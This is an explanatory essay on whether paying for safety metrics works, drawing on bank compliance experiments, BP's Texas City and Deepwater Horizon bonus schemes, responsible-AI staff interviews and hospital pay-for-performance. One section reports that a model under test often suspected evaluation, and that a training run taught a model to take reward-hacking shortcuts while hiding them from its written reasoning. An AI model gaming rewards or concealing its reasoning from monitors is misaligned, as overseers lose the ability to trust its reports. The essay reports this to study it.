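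The proportion of people who complied was up to 25.1 percentage points higher under fixed pay than under profit-linked pay. One of the experimenters explained in *Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019), sent to Australia's bank regulator, that this figure refers to people who complied consistently, after controlling for age, gender, personality and other differences. The raw figures from PFL Research are similar, with 68.6% complying on fixed pay and 42.3% on profit-linked pay. People on fixed pay made 28.4 investments on average, against 30.3 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups made the same number of investments that respected the limit.

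This result supports weakening the reward for profit more than it supports adding a reward for safety. Participants on profit-linked pay already had a safety metric in their pay, since they lost money if a check caught them over the limit, but they were still less careful than people with no profit to gain. The reason may be that, with one transaction in five facing a check, breaking the limit pays on average unless the fine is at least four times the gain. Sheedy and colleagues did not test a bonus for compliance, so they did not show that one would fail.

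The share of people who complied was also 16.3 percentage points higher when the workplace description focused on risk than when it focused on profit. No group had both fixed pay and the risk-focused description, so the study could not test whether the two gains would add up.

They also think that pay affected compliance partly by changing how people saw the culture around them. "The effect is felt via risk culture," Sheedy said in *Are Profit-Based Incentives Compatible with a Risk Culture?* (2017), a press release from FINSIA, the professional body that helped recruit the participants. Tam (2017) reached the same conclusion in a thesis on the same 269 people, measuring culture by their perceptions of how far others complied. If this is right, paying for profit can erode a safety culture even when no safety score is involved, because staff take the pay formula as evidence of what management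 really wants. The evidence for this effect through culture is weaker than the evidence on compliance, because participants answered the question about culture at the end of the session, and someone who has just broken a rule has a motive to think that everybody does.

Unlike engineers at an AI developer, the bankers had a clear limit and could work out with a calculator whether an investment exceeded it. Staying within the limit was therefore closer to counted safety work, and the experiment didn't test whether people look for dangers that no rule mentions. The participants on fixed pay kept up their effort for an hour, but that doesn't show people would do so for a year.

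One smaller finding may apply better to AI developers. People complied more when the researchers spared them some of the calculations. FINSIA says this is probably because tired people are worse at resisting temptation. If so, a less hectic launch schedule could make engineers more careful without changing their pay.

The submission to the regulator suggested that banks could reward good staff through promotions instead of annual bonuses. Promotions come less often, so managers can judge a longer record. For an AI developer, this approach would help only if promotions depended less on shipping products than bonuses do.

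### Senior managers in hazardous industries

Few companies are likely to stop rewarding profit altogether, but they can reward safety as well. Analysts of BP's disasters had found that the company's incentives worked against process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks, and had recommended that companies add process safety indicators to their bonus schemes. *Do incentives work?* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014) examined whether companies had done so and whether it was a good idea. Maslen and Hopkins interviewed and observed managers and read documents at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining.

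People in these companies were uncomfortable with the thought that money might influence safety decisions. Maslen and Hopkins argue that incentives influenced their priorities all the same, because a bonus appeals to more than self-interest and is also a sign to managers that the company approves of them and values their contribution. They conclude that if companies continue to use incentives for financial results, they must use them for safety too, above all for preventing major accidents.

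That conclusion is conditional, and it is compatible with the Australian experiment, since a company that stopped paying for profit would have less need to pay for safety. But it also gives a reason why a safety bonus might work better than you would expect from its size. If a manager responds to approval, a modest payment can matter to him even when his shares are worth far more, and so can praise without payment.

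The size of the bonus still matters. *Risky Rewards*, by Hopkins and Maslen, found that bonuses for financial performance generally outweigh those for safety, overwhelmingly so for top leaders, who focus on what pays them more. A token reward would also do little to change how the engineer with 40 hours divides her time. If her company raised the pull of counted safety work from 1 to 1.5 instead of 4, she would spend about 4 hours on it instead of 17.8.

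Interviews can show how managers think about their bonuses, but they are a poor measure of how much the bonuses change what managers do, because people may not notice the influence or may not want to admit it. The study also didn't compare accident rates at companies with and without safety incentives, so it supports the claim that rewards redirect attention but doesn't show that this prevents accidents. Senior managers also control budgets, while an engineer who can't move a deadline may have less room to act on the same incentive.

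### Responsible-AI staff on work that didn't count

People who did responsible-AI work inside technology companies described the same problem before the current generation of AI models. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova et al. (2020) interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations, and the interviewers heard more generally that evaluations did not account for it. Some of the work was valuable. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. People did this safety work from conviction, sometimes at a risk to their careers.

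*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on 25 interviews, most of them with ethics staff at technology companies. Teams at these companies worked towards "North Star" metrics, which are headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues found that companies were likely to judge individuals by how much they contributed to those numbers, so an employee who held up a launch to examine an ethical concern put a promotion at risk. One Trust and Safety worker said that quarterly goals got in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early in his career, someone had told him that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric would change everything.

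More recent accounts suggest that the problem remains. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, who set a product team's priorities, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. "Promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff," one of the managers told them. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said they were unclear about what responsible use would look like. It is hard for a company to reward responsible use if neither employees nor their managers can describe it.

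Smith and colleagues also compared respondents' practices with the conditions they reported at work. Respondents with clear incentives were more likely to have adopted six of the eight practices studied, and the link was strongest for practices that require more resources, such as audits. For two less demanding practices, protecting private data and documenting how a system works, the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that conviction alone is enough to get people to do quick safety tasks, but not work that delays a launch.

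The pattern is only an association. Companies that reward responsible work may also care more about it in other ways, and leaders' commitment was associated with all eight practices. Most respondents also worked outside the technology industry, in fields such as manufacturing and retail, and many were probably using AI tools built by other companies.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the subject, covering 161 studies. More than 120 of these mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff said that evaluations were superficial for lack of time, and that colleagues chose other projects because those had more resources. Interviews were by far the most common method, and only two studies ran a controlled experiment. The review therefore shows that the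 complaint is widespread, but not how much changing performance reviews would help. Interviewees may also exaggerate the neglect of work they care about.

Deng and colleagues report a finding that complicates the case against scoring. Some staff feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise, and the cause was a shortage of time and people, not a score. Box-ticking can evidently spread even in a company that gives nobody credit for safety. A developer that adds a safety item to its reviews but leaves every deadline in place may therefore get box-ticking from both the score and the shortage of time.

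The staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also struggled to supply the missing metric. When they recommended software for testing whether a model was fair to different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. An intern called James had to find proof that slowing down a platform would save the company more money than it cost, but he never saw proof that strong while he worked there. Ali and colleagues point out that staff could have spent this measurement time on practices likely to make the products more responsible.

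## Why a good safety score can hide a growing danger

A company with the wrong safety metric may collect accurate figures for years and wrongly believe that it is measuring safety. The best-documented example is BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of an open stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had recently had its best results ever on the measure that decided the safety part of its bonus.

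### What BP counted at Texas City

Refinery engineers separate process safety from personal safety, which concerns falls, burns and other injuries to individual workers. Harnesses and seat belts protect individuals but do nothing about process safety problems such as a corroded pipe or a broken level gauge.

The safety portion of BP's bonuses rewarded only personal safety, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation. The refinery's bonus scheme gave "cost leadership" 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the safety portion depended only on the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. That rate excludes deaths, so the formula did not count the three people who died at the refinery in 2004.

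Managers also had personal performance contracts that affected their pay. These did cover deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but they included no measure of process safety. Health, safety and environment together typically made up less than 20% of the weight. A manager who put off replacing a thinning pipe would presumably score better on costs and no worse on safety, unless the pipe burst and hurt someone that year. In 2004 the site's leaders added a 25% cut in maintenance spending to their goals.

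In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of the company's refining and marketing business that the site had a "best ever" injury rate. But the number of leaks from its pipes and vessels had risen from 399 to 607 a year in two years. The US Chemical Safety Board took the leak figures from the Baker panel, an independent group led by former US secretary of state James Baker, which BP had set up at the board's urging. By August, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of that year's process-safety losses across BP's refineries, some $136 million.

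People who worked at the refinery knew it was dangerous. Late in 2004 it hired consultants, who surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants thought this was because injuries counted for or against a manager during the current job, while the effects of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else had taken over. According to a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

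Executives still relied on the injury rate. The vice president responsible for safety across BP's refineries told investigators that the leadership had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injuries were down. Shortly before the explosion, the refinery's head congratulated supervisors on safety efforts that had persuaded another vice president to raise their bonus scores. The annual refining and marketing report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety and omitted the three deaths.

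This case can't show how often a good injury record accompanies a deteriorating plant, because nobody has written a comparable report on refineries that had a similar bonus formula but didn't explode. The bonus also didn't start the deterioration, since the refinery's owners had already cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. But the vice president's account shows that the injury rate did affect a decision, by giving executives a reason not to intervene at the refinery.

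Texas City also provides some evidence for tying bonuses to safety metrics. Until 2003, the bonus formula included the rate at which staff completed process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended by an audit. BP then removed it. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. Budget cuts could explain some of it. But if the manager was right, the bonus got people to do the work it covered, which makes it even more serious that BP left out the work that prevents explosions.

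In 2004, three of BP's senior process-safety engineers published an article on the lessons of a large fire and two other serious incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They warned that days away from work were not a good indication of process safety. One of the three was the process-safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery, but the refinery's bonus formula did not change after the article appeared.

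### Transocean's bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

After the explosion, BP began tracking fires, leaks and overdue inspections at its refineries and reporting them to senior executives. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) accepted this as an adequate response. BP was slower to apply this lesson offshore. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people.

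The board's investigators found in 2012 that Transocean judged safety mainly by two numbers, its recordable injuries and a measure called the "Total Potential Severity Rate". The company gave itself a score of zero for injuries in 2010. Insurance Journal reported that its score on the severity rate was still good enough for its top managers to receive safety bonuses. This can happen whenever a company adds several safety scores together, because a good score on one can make up for a catastrophe on another.

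On the day of the explosion, company executives were visiting the rig, partly to praise the crew for having had no injuries that kept anyone off work. At Texas City, contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their injury record. Both groups had avoided the accidents their employers counted, and investigators did not report that either had falsified its record.

The rig had more useful warning signs. A little over a month before the disaster, the crew was slow to respond to a "kick", an unexpected flow of oil or gas into the well that can come before a blowout. BP looked into it, but Transocean seems to have changed nothing. The number of kicks and how quickly crews responded to them would have been measures much more closely related to the accident that followed.

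The US agency that oversaw offshore drilling made the same mistake as the companies. It gave BP and Transocean 15 safety awards over several years, and made BP a finalist for another, using criteria that mostly concerned personal safety. The Baker panel said it did not believe the problems it found were limited to BP. Outside raters of AI developers could repeat the agency's mistake if they grade companies on whatever figures the companies already collect.

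An AI developer also has frequent small failures and rare large ones. Its chatbot gives rude or false answers every day, and staff can count them. Theft of a model's weights, or a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, may never have happened at that company. A team could halve the number of rude answers without doing anything to protect the weights. AI developers also have much less to go on than refinery engineers, who had decades of accidents from which to learn what comes before an explosion.

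### Ten years without a disaster

Paying managers for avoiding the disaster itself, rather than for their results on substitute measures, would not work because disasters are too rare.

Suppose a careful manager runs a site with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless manager runs one with a 5% chance. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is

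(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of ten clean years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for the careful manager and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the careless one. If directors at first thought they were equally likely to have hired either manager, then after ten clean years they would put the chance that they had hired the careful one at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. They would need 72 clean years to be 95% sure. Few managers stay in a job for even ten years, and 86% of careless managers who left after three would have a perfect record.

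If the company also paid a $100,000 bonus for every year without a catastrophe, the careful manager would collect it in 99% of years and the careless one in 95%, so being careful would be worth an average of $4,000 a year. A manager who could earn more than that by saving on maintenance would still make more money by being careless. To outweigh a $50,000 bonus for low costs, the no-catastrophe bonus would have to be more than $1.25 million a year, and the company would pay it to careless managers in 19 years out of 20. This calculation leaves out the manager's fear of killing people or losing the job, which probably does more for safety than the bonus.

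A regulator tracking a hundred sites could tell a 1% annual risk of catastrophe from a 5% risk within a few years, since the sites would average one catastrophe a year at the lower risk and five at the higher. This would be harder with AI, because there are far fewer than a hundred leading developers. A regulator also couldn't tell from an industry-wide figure which managers are careless.

With AI, the danger may also be growing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year as models become more capable. A developer then has a 94% chance of getting through the first six years without one. In the seventh year the chance is 6.4%, slightly more than in the first six combined. Executives entering that year with a clean record might well conclude that their precautions were working. The doubling is hypothetical, but any steady growth in risk makes a clean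 record a worse guide to the coming year.

Events that happen hundreds of times a year are much more informative. If leaks at Texas City had occurred independently and at a constant rate, a yearly count of 399 would typically have varied by about 20 in either direction by chance. The count rose by 208. Leaks are also worth counting because a refinery fire or explosion usually begins with one. The board found that BP tracked its leaks but did not manage them.

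The American refining industry adopted a standard for such indicators in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the standard's four tiers, two of them suitable for national public reporting and two for use inside a plant. To do the same, an AI developer would have to work out which small events come before a large one. Unauthorized attempts to access a model's weights are a reasonable guess for what would precede their theft. Guesses about what would precede a model deceiving its developers are less certain.

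### Five numbers an AI developer could use

Incidents are the obvious thing to count, and the arithmetic above applies to the worst of them. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but the number found depends on how hard people look. A developer learns that its model helped someone write malware only if someone checks, so a team with better monitoring will find more cases. If the score is the number of cases found, that team will get a worse score. The count also falls when staff stop reporting incidents.

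Training completion rates are easier to collect but less useful to a manager. In 2004 nearly every employee at BP's Texas City refinery took new training in safe behaviour, and under the same programme staff recorded 48,000 observations of people at work. Both figures would look excellent in a performance review. But the observations didn't typically cover process safety, and BP was not using simulators to train operators for hazardous situations, such as a tower filling beyond its limits. An AI developer could similarly put every engineer through a course on passwords and phishing without teaching any of them what to do when a model behaves strangely in a test.

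The number of flaws closed is a better measure, since closing each one takes at least some work. But an overall completion rate can still hide a low rate on the tasks that matter most. Texas City completed 79% of its process-safety tasks in 2004 but only 33% of those that came from investigating actual incidents, which were presumably the ones most clearly linked to the next accident. AI models add another complication. Repairing a faulty line of code usually fixes the fault, but a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer when a user rewords it, even though the flaw is listed as closed.

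Evaluations are the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. The number of evaluations does not measure how thorough they were. A team might run a hundred multiple-choice tests on biological weapons and learn little about whether the model could guide a novice through the laboratory work. The number also does not show whether the developer acted on a bad result or launched the model on schedule anyway.

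Before the Texas City explosion, staff had to analyse whether it was safe to put contractors' trailers near the unit. They marked the analysis as complete without seriously assessing the hazard, so a count of completed safety analyses would have included it. Some of the trailers stood as little as 121 feet from the unit, and all 15 people who died were in or around them.

The remaining option is a model's scores on safety tests, which look like the best choice because they measure the model rather than the paperwork. These scores can go wrong in two ways even when staff don't cheat.

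### When the model's score rises by itself

Safety scores can rise because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this across dozens of language models. It combined each model's results on general tests, such as reasoning and knowledge, into one capability score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety score rise, and present the gain as progress on safety.

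A safety team could therefore earn a bonus in a performance review for someone else's work. Suppose the team's benchmark score rises from 70 to 80 in a year, but a typical model with the same general ability as the new one scores 79. The team can take credit for about one point. A manager who looked only at the raw score would reward all ten, and would make the same mistake the next year if the company bought more computing power. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to use safety measures they can separate from general capability. Subtracting the typical model's score is a crude way to do that.

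The finding makes the benchmarks poor evidence of what a particular employee did. They are still useful, because a model that gives fewer false answers is safer to use, whatever the reason. The models in the study are old, and a benchmark that correlated with capability in 2024 may not today. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison with its own models before using a score in anyone's review.

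Test scores are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that its behaviour might be under evaluation.

Google found a case in which a safety metric improved while the behaviour it measured got worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. One sign is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade in training by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning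 too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong, reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

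A manager scored on the first of these numbers would have looked successful. If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning would miss had roughly quadrupled, and nobody at Google had to cheat for this to happen.

This was one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the cause is fairly clear. In a comparable run, Google's researchers hid the reasoning so that the penalty no longer applied to it directly, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That text is useful as a warning only as long as training doesn't reward the model for making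 it look clean.

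## What happened when hospitals were paid for quality

Since the early 2000s, American and British health services have paid hospitals and family doctors partly according to quality scores, known as pay for performance. Doctors and nurses already have strong reasons not to harm people, as most safety staff at AI developers presumably do. Researchers have studied scoring in medicine more than in any other profession with strong ethics. They could also compare places that paid for quality with places that didn't, which investigators of a refinery explosion can't do.

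Most of the schemes used activity metrics that scored care processes, meaning the treatments and checks that medical guidelines recommend, such as giving antibiotics on time. Researchers often judged the hospital schemes by an outcome metric, the share of patients who died within 30 days.

### The Premier demonstration

In 2003 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, started the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, run by a hospital alliance called Premier. Hospitals in the top tenth on quality earned a bonus of 2% of their Medicare payments, and those in the next tenth earned 1% (Irshad, Janko and Koshy 2013, *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance*). The bonuses were small. In the second year, 115 hospitals shared $8.7 million (California Healthline, *Study*), an average of about $76,000 each.

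In early 2007 Premier announced that its hospitals had improved overall quality by 11.8% and saved the lives of 1,284 heart-attack patients, Patient Care Online reported. The *New England Journal of Medicine* responded by releasing an independent study ahead of schedule. It compared 207 of the paid hospitals with 406 others that published their quality figures but received no bonuses. The hospitals without bonuses had also improved, and the bonuses accounted for at most 4.1 percentage points of improvement over two years. An AI developer that introduces safety bonuses and then announces better safety scores usually has no such comparison group, so it would have trouble telling how much of the improvement the bonuses caused.

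The gain in care processes had mostly disappeared after five years. Ashish Jha and colleagues (2012) compared death rates at 252 Premier hospitals and 3,363 hospitals that only published their results, using the records of more than 6 million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery. At the start, about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days. The rate fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both groups. Jha and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where the programme paid hospitals for patient survival.

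Premier's hospitals had volunteered, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Arnold Epstein, a co-author, gave another explanation in a press release from the Harvard School of Public Health (2012), saying that the incentives were small and patient outcomes were not the main focus. The study gives little support to his point about small incentives. Jha and colleagues write that hospitals eligible for larger bonuses did not do significantly better on deaths, in a passage quoted by PNHP, a group that campaigns for national health insurance.

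The second half is more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that prompt antibiotics lower a pneumonia patient's chance of dying from 13% to 12%. A hospital that goes from treating 90% of these patients promptly to treating 94% improves its score by 4 points but prevents only 4 deaths per 10,000 patients. So the score can be accurate, and the treatment worth giving, even if the bonus has no visible effect on deaths.

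### England's Advancing Quality programme

In October 2008 all 24 eligible hospital organisations in northwest England joined Advancing Quality, a scheme modelled on Premier. In the first year, hospitals in the top quarter earned an extra 4% on their income from the scored conditions, and those in the next quarter earned 2%. Hospital executives agreed to pass the money to the clinical teams that had earned it. The scheme also gave hospitals training and software, and published their results.

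The first evaluation of the English scheme was far more encouraging than Premier's. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) covered 134,435 patients with pneumonia, heart failure or heart attacks, from 18 months before the scheme began to 18 months after. It compared them with patients who had the same conditions at 132 other English hospitals, and with patients at all the hospitals who had six conditions the scheme didn't pay for. The death rate fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to these groups, equivalent to about 890 fewer deaths, with a plausible range of 260 to 1,500. Only the fall for pneumonia was statistically significant on its own.

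Part of that 1.3 may not have been a benefit. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with the rest of England, deaths from the paid conditions fell by 0.88 points and deaths from the six unpaid conditions rose by 0.39 points, though the rise could have been chance. The two figures add up to almost exactly 1.3. If the headline number arose that way, nearly a third of it came from patients with unpaid conditions doing worse, which made the results for the paid conditions look better.

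Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, then followed the same 24 organisations for 42 months and compared them with 137 others. Death rates for the conditions covered by the payments kept falling in the northwest, but over the last two years they fell by 0.7 percentage points more elsewhere. By the end, the northwest's advantage was 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

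One possible reason is that the rules had changed. After the first year, hospitals no longer had to beat each other to earn the main payment. From April 2010, they had to reach a fixed level, based on first-year scores, to recover income that the health service had withheld. The money at stake stayed at £3.2 million a year, but a hospital already above that level had little reason to improve further. In interviews that Britteon and colleagues cite, staff described the original competition as a main driver of change, along with published results that managers sometimes used to shame doctors. Another possible reason is that the other hospitals caught up.

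Kristensen and colleagues found one sign that the scheme had spread good habits. In the later period, deaths from unpaid conditions fell by 1.2 points more in the northwest than elsewhere. To investigate, Britteon and colleagues followed 3.7 million emergency patients with any of 50 unpaid conditions and sorted them by how many patients with paid conditions their doctor also treated. Deaths rose by 0.32 points relative to the rest of England among patients whose doctors treated no one with a paid condition and had no colleagues who did. The scheme can't have drawn these doctors' attention to other patients, so Britteon and colleagues infer that hospitals had moved shared resources towards patients with paid conditions. That would be the displacement Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts, but at the level of a whole organisation.

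Doctors who did treat paid patients seem to have learned from it. For each paid patient a doctor saw per quarter, deaths among her unpaid patients fell by 0.008 points. At that rate, about 40 paid patients a quarter would cancel the harm, but the average was 33. Both the harm and the learning effect are tentative findings, because neither was statistically significant when the researchers used paid patients' share of a doctor's caseload instead of their number, and because they had only one year of data from before the scheme. At an AI developer, the equivalent harm would come from giving a team with a scored safety target priority for computing power while a team looking into something unscored waits.

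### Medicare's national programmes

The United States extended pay for performance to most of its hospitals in October 2012, before either English study had appeared. Under value-based purchasing, Medicare withholds a small share of payments from more than 3,500 hospitals and redistributes it according to their performance scores. *Association between the Value-Based Purchasing pay for performance program and patient mortality in US hospitals* (Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2016) compared participating hospitals with exempt ones and found no significant difference in mortality trends.

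A second programme fines hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of leaving. Readmissions fell, but part of the apparent decline came from a change in how diagnoses were recorded. Medicare adjusts each hospital's rate for how ill its patients are, using the diagnoses that hospitals list on their claims. At about the time the programme began, a new electronic standard let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. This made patients look sicker on paper without any cheating by hospitals, so the same number of returns produced a better adjusted rate. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that allowing for this removed 48% of the apparent decline.

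The fines may also have done harm. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) found that more heart-failure and pneumonia patients died within 30 days of leaving hospital after the programme was announced. Readmission rates can't show whether a hospital is looking after patients well at home or turning them away. Other researchers, using different methods, attribute the rise in deaths to earlier trends, and the question remains open.

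*Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* uses hospital records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016 to study these two programmes together with a third, and reports no consistent improvement associated with them. Wider reviews are only slightly more favourable. *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling* (2025) cites a review of 34 hospital schemes in rich countries, about half of which had never been evaluated statistically. The rest had produced limited improvement, and their bonuses were usually small. It also cites an analysis that found a larger response to schemes that paid for processes than to those that paid for health outcomes. *General practice incentives*, a review of the international literature on family doctors, similarly finds small gains in care processes and insufficient evidence on patients' health.

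### When the payments stopped

Britain's scheme for family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, involved much more money. When it began in 2004, it had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20% to 25% of a practice's income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and compared each indicator with its trend before payment. The typical indicator was 6.1 percentage points above trend after one year but only 0.7 above after three years, when nearly half of the indicators were at or below trend.

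That comparison may be a little harsh. Care had been improving before 2004, and some indicators were so close to 100% that the trend could not have continued. The gains were largest where practices had started low, and for time-consuming tasks such as checking the feet of people with diabetes.

British governments later withdrew many of the payments, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how performance changed without them. Across 31 indicators that lost their payment, Ho and colleagues found a typical fall of 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three. The set of indicators studied after payments began differs from the set studied after they ended, but researchers could follow 14 indicators through both changes. On those 14, practices were 1.4 points above trend three years after payment started and 3.9 below it three years after payment ended.

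*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) analysed the records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. The health service had stopped paying for 12 indicators in 2014 and kept paying for 6 others. All 12 fell within a year, while the other 6 hardly changed. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland, which abolished the whole payment scheme in 2016, with England, which kept it. A year later, 12 of 16 indicators had dropped in Scotland relative to England.

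Doctors may have stopped giving the care, or they may have kept giving it but stopped recording it. Comparing the size of each drop in recorded care with how the information entered the patient's record helps to show which happened.

| Indicator | How it reached the record | Change in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure | Doctor entered it | −62.3 after one year | Minchin and colleagues |
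| Care plan for people with serious mental illness | Doctor ticked a box | −40.2 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
| Foot check for people with diabetes | Doctor ticked a box | −22.8 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
| Blood pressure under control in people with high blood pressure | Doctor typed the reading, in a field that counted or in free text | −13.7 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
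| Thyroid test for people with an underactive thyroid | Laboratory result arrived automatically | −12.1 after one year | Minchin and colleagues |
| Blood sugar below the loosest limit in people with diabetes | Laboratory result arrived automatically | −5.0 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
| Blood-thinning drugs for people with heart disease | Mostly electronic prescriptions | −1.4 after three years, possibly chance | Morales and colleagues |

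The biggest falls are in the items that depended on a doctor ticking or typing something. Most of the 62-point fall in lifestyle advice probably reflects less recording, because doctors are unlikely to have stopped talking about salt and exercise with most of their patients in a single year. But some care did stop, because thyroid tests, which no doctor has to remember to record, fell by 12 points. Morales and colleagues conclude that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on real care, and the table supports that conclusion.

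The same doubt applies to the gains when payment began, since doctors can raise their scores by recording work they were already doing. Some went further, and Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood-pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the target and systematically lower than readings at other times of the year. Hospital admissions for the conditions in the scheme fell after 2004, but deaths from them fell no faster than in comparable countries. Care that the scheme never paid for scored about 2 points below trend after three years, and patients reported slightly worse continuity with their doctors.

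AI developers keep both kinds of records. A system can automatically log that a test ran on a model before launch, but an engineer has to declare that she considered the risks. If a developer ties both to a bonus, declarations will probably increase faster than logged tests and mean less. If it later drops the bonus, declarations will probably fall sharply, and managers could wrongly conclude that engineers have become much less careful unless they also look at the automatic logs.

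### Paying the doctor or the team

Nearly all of these schemes paid organisations. The best evidence on whom to pay comes from a randomised trial in 12 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Effects of Individual Physician-Level and Practice-Level Financial Incentives on Hypertension Care* (Petersen, Simpson and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which recruited 83 doctors and 42 other staff, such as nurses and pharmacists. Three clinics paid each doctor for their own results in treating high blood pressure, three shared a payment across the team, three did both, and three offered no incentive. Every four months, reviewers who did not know the purpose of the study checked the records of 40 randomly chosen patients per doctor.

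| Who received the money | Average total per doctor | Gain over unpaid clinics, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual doctor | $2,672 | 8.4 | 2.4 to 13.0 |
| The team | $1,648 | 3.2 | −1.5 to 8.9 |
| Both | $4,270 | 5.1 | 0.0 to 10.6 |

The gain is the increase in the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control or whose doctor responded properly when it was high. Only individual payment produced a statistically significant gain. Doctors who received both payments earned the most but improved less than those who received only individual payments, so the amount paid can't explain the pattern.

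But the ranges overlap so much that the trial doesn't show that paying individuals works better than paying teams. The individually paid doctors also started at 75%, against 86% in the clinics that got no bonuses, which left them more room to improve. At two of the sites that paid only the team, participants told interviewers they didn't know who else was in it. A bonus for an AI developer's model-security team might work better if its members sit together and work on the same problem.

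None of the payments led doctors to prescribe the recommended drugs significantly more often than unpaid doctors did. Twelve months after the payments and feedback reports stopped, the paid doctors had lost a significant part of their gain on blood pressure, but not all of it. The individual payments were about 1.6% of a doctor's salary.

Because doctors can't fully control a patient's blood pressure, Petersen and colleagues paid them for either a good reading or the right response to a bad one. An AI developer could use a similar rule. An engineer who found that her own mistake had left model weights exposed would then earn as much for reporting and fixing it as a colleague with nothing to report.

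Hysong, SoRelle and colleagues (2017) interviewed 65 people at the same clinics for *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension*. The interviewees feared that the payments might harm patients but described no actual cases, and some said the scheme had led them to learn more. The clearest unwanted effect was better paperwork without better care. One doctor who received individual payments said he now knew "how to play the game" after discovering that a second blood-pressure reading didn't count if he put it only in his notes.

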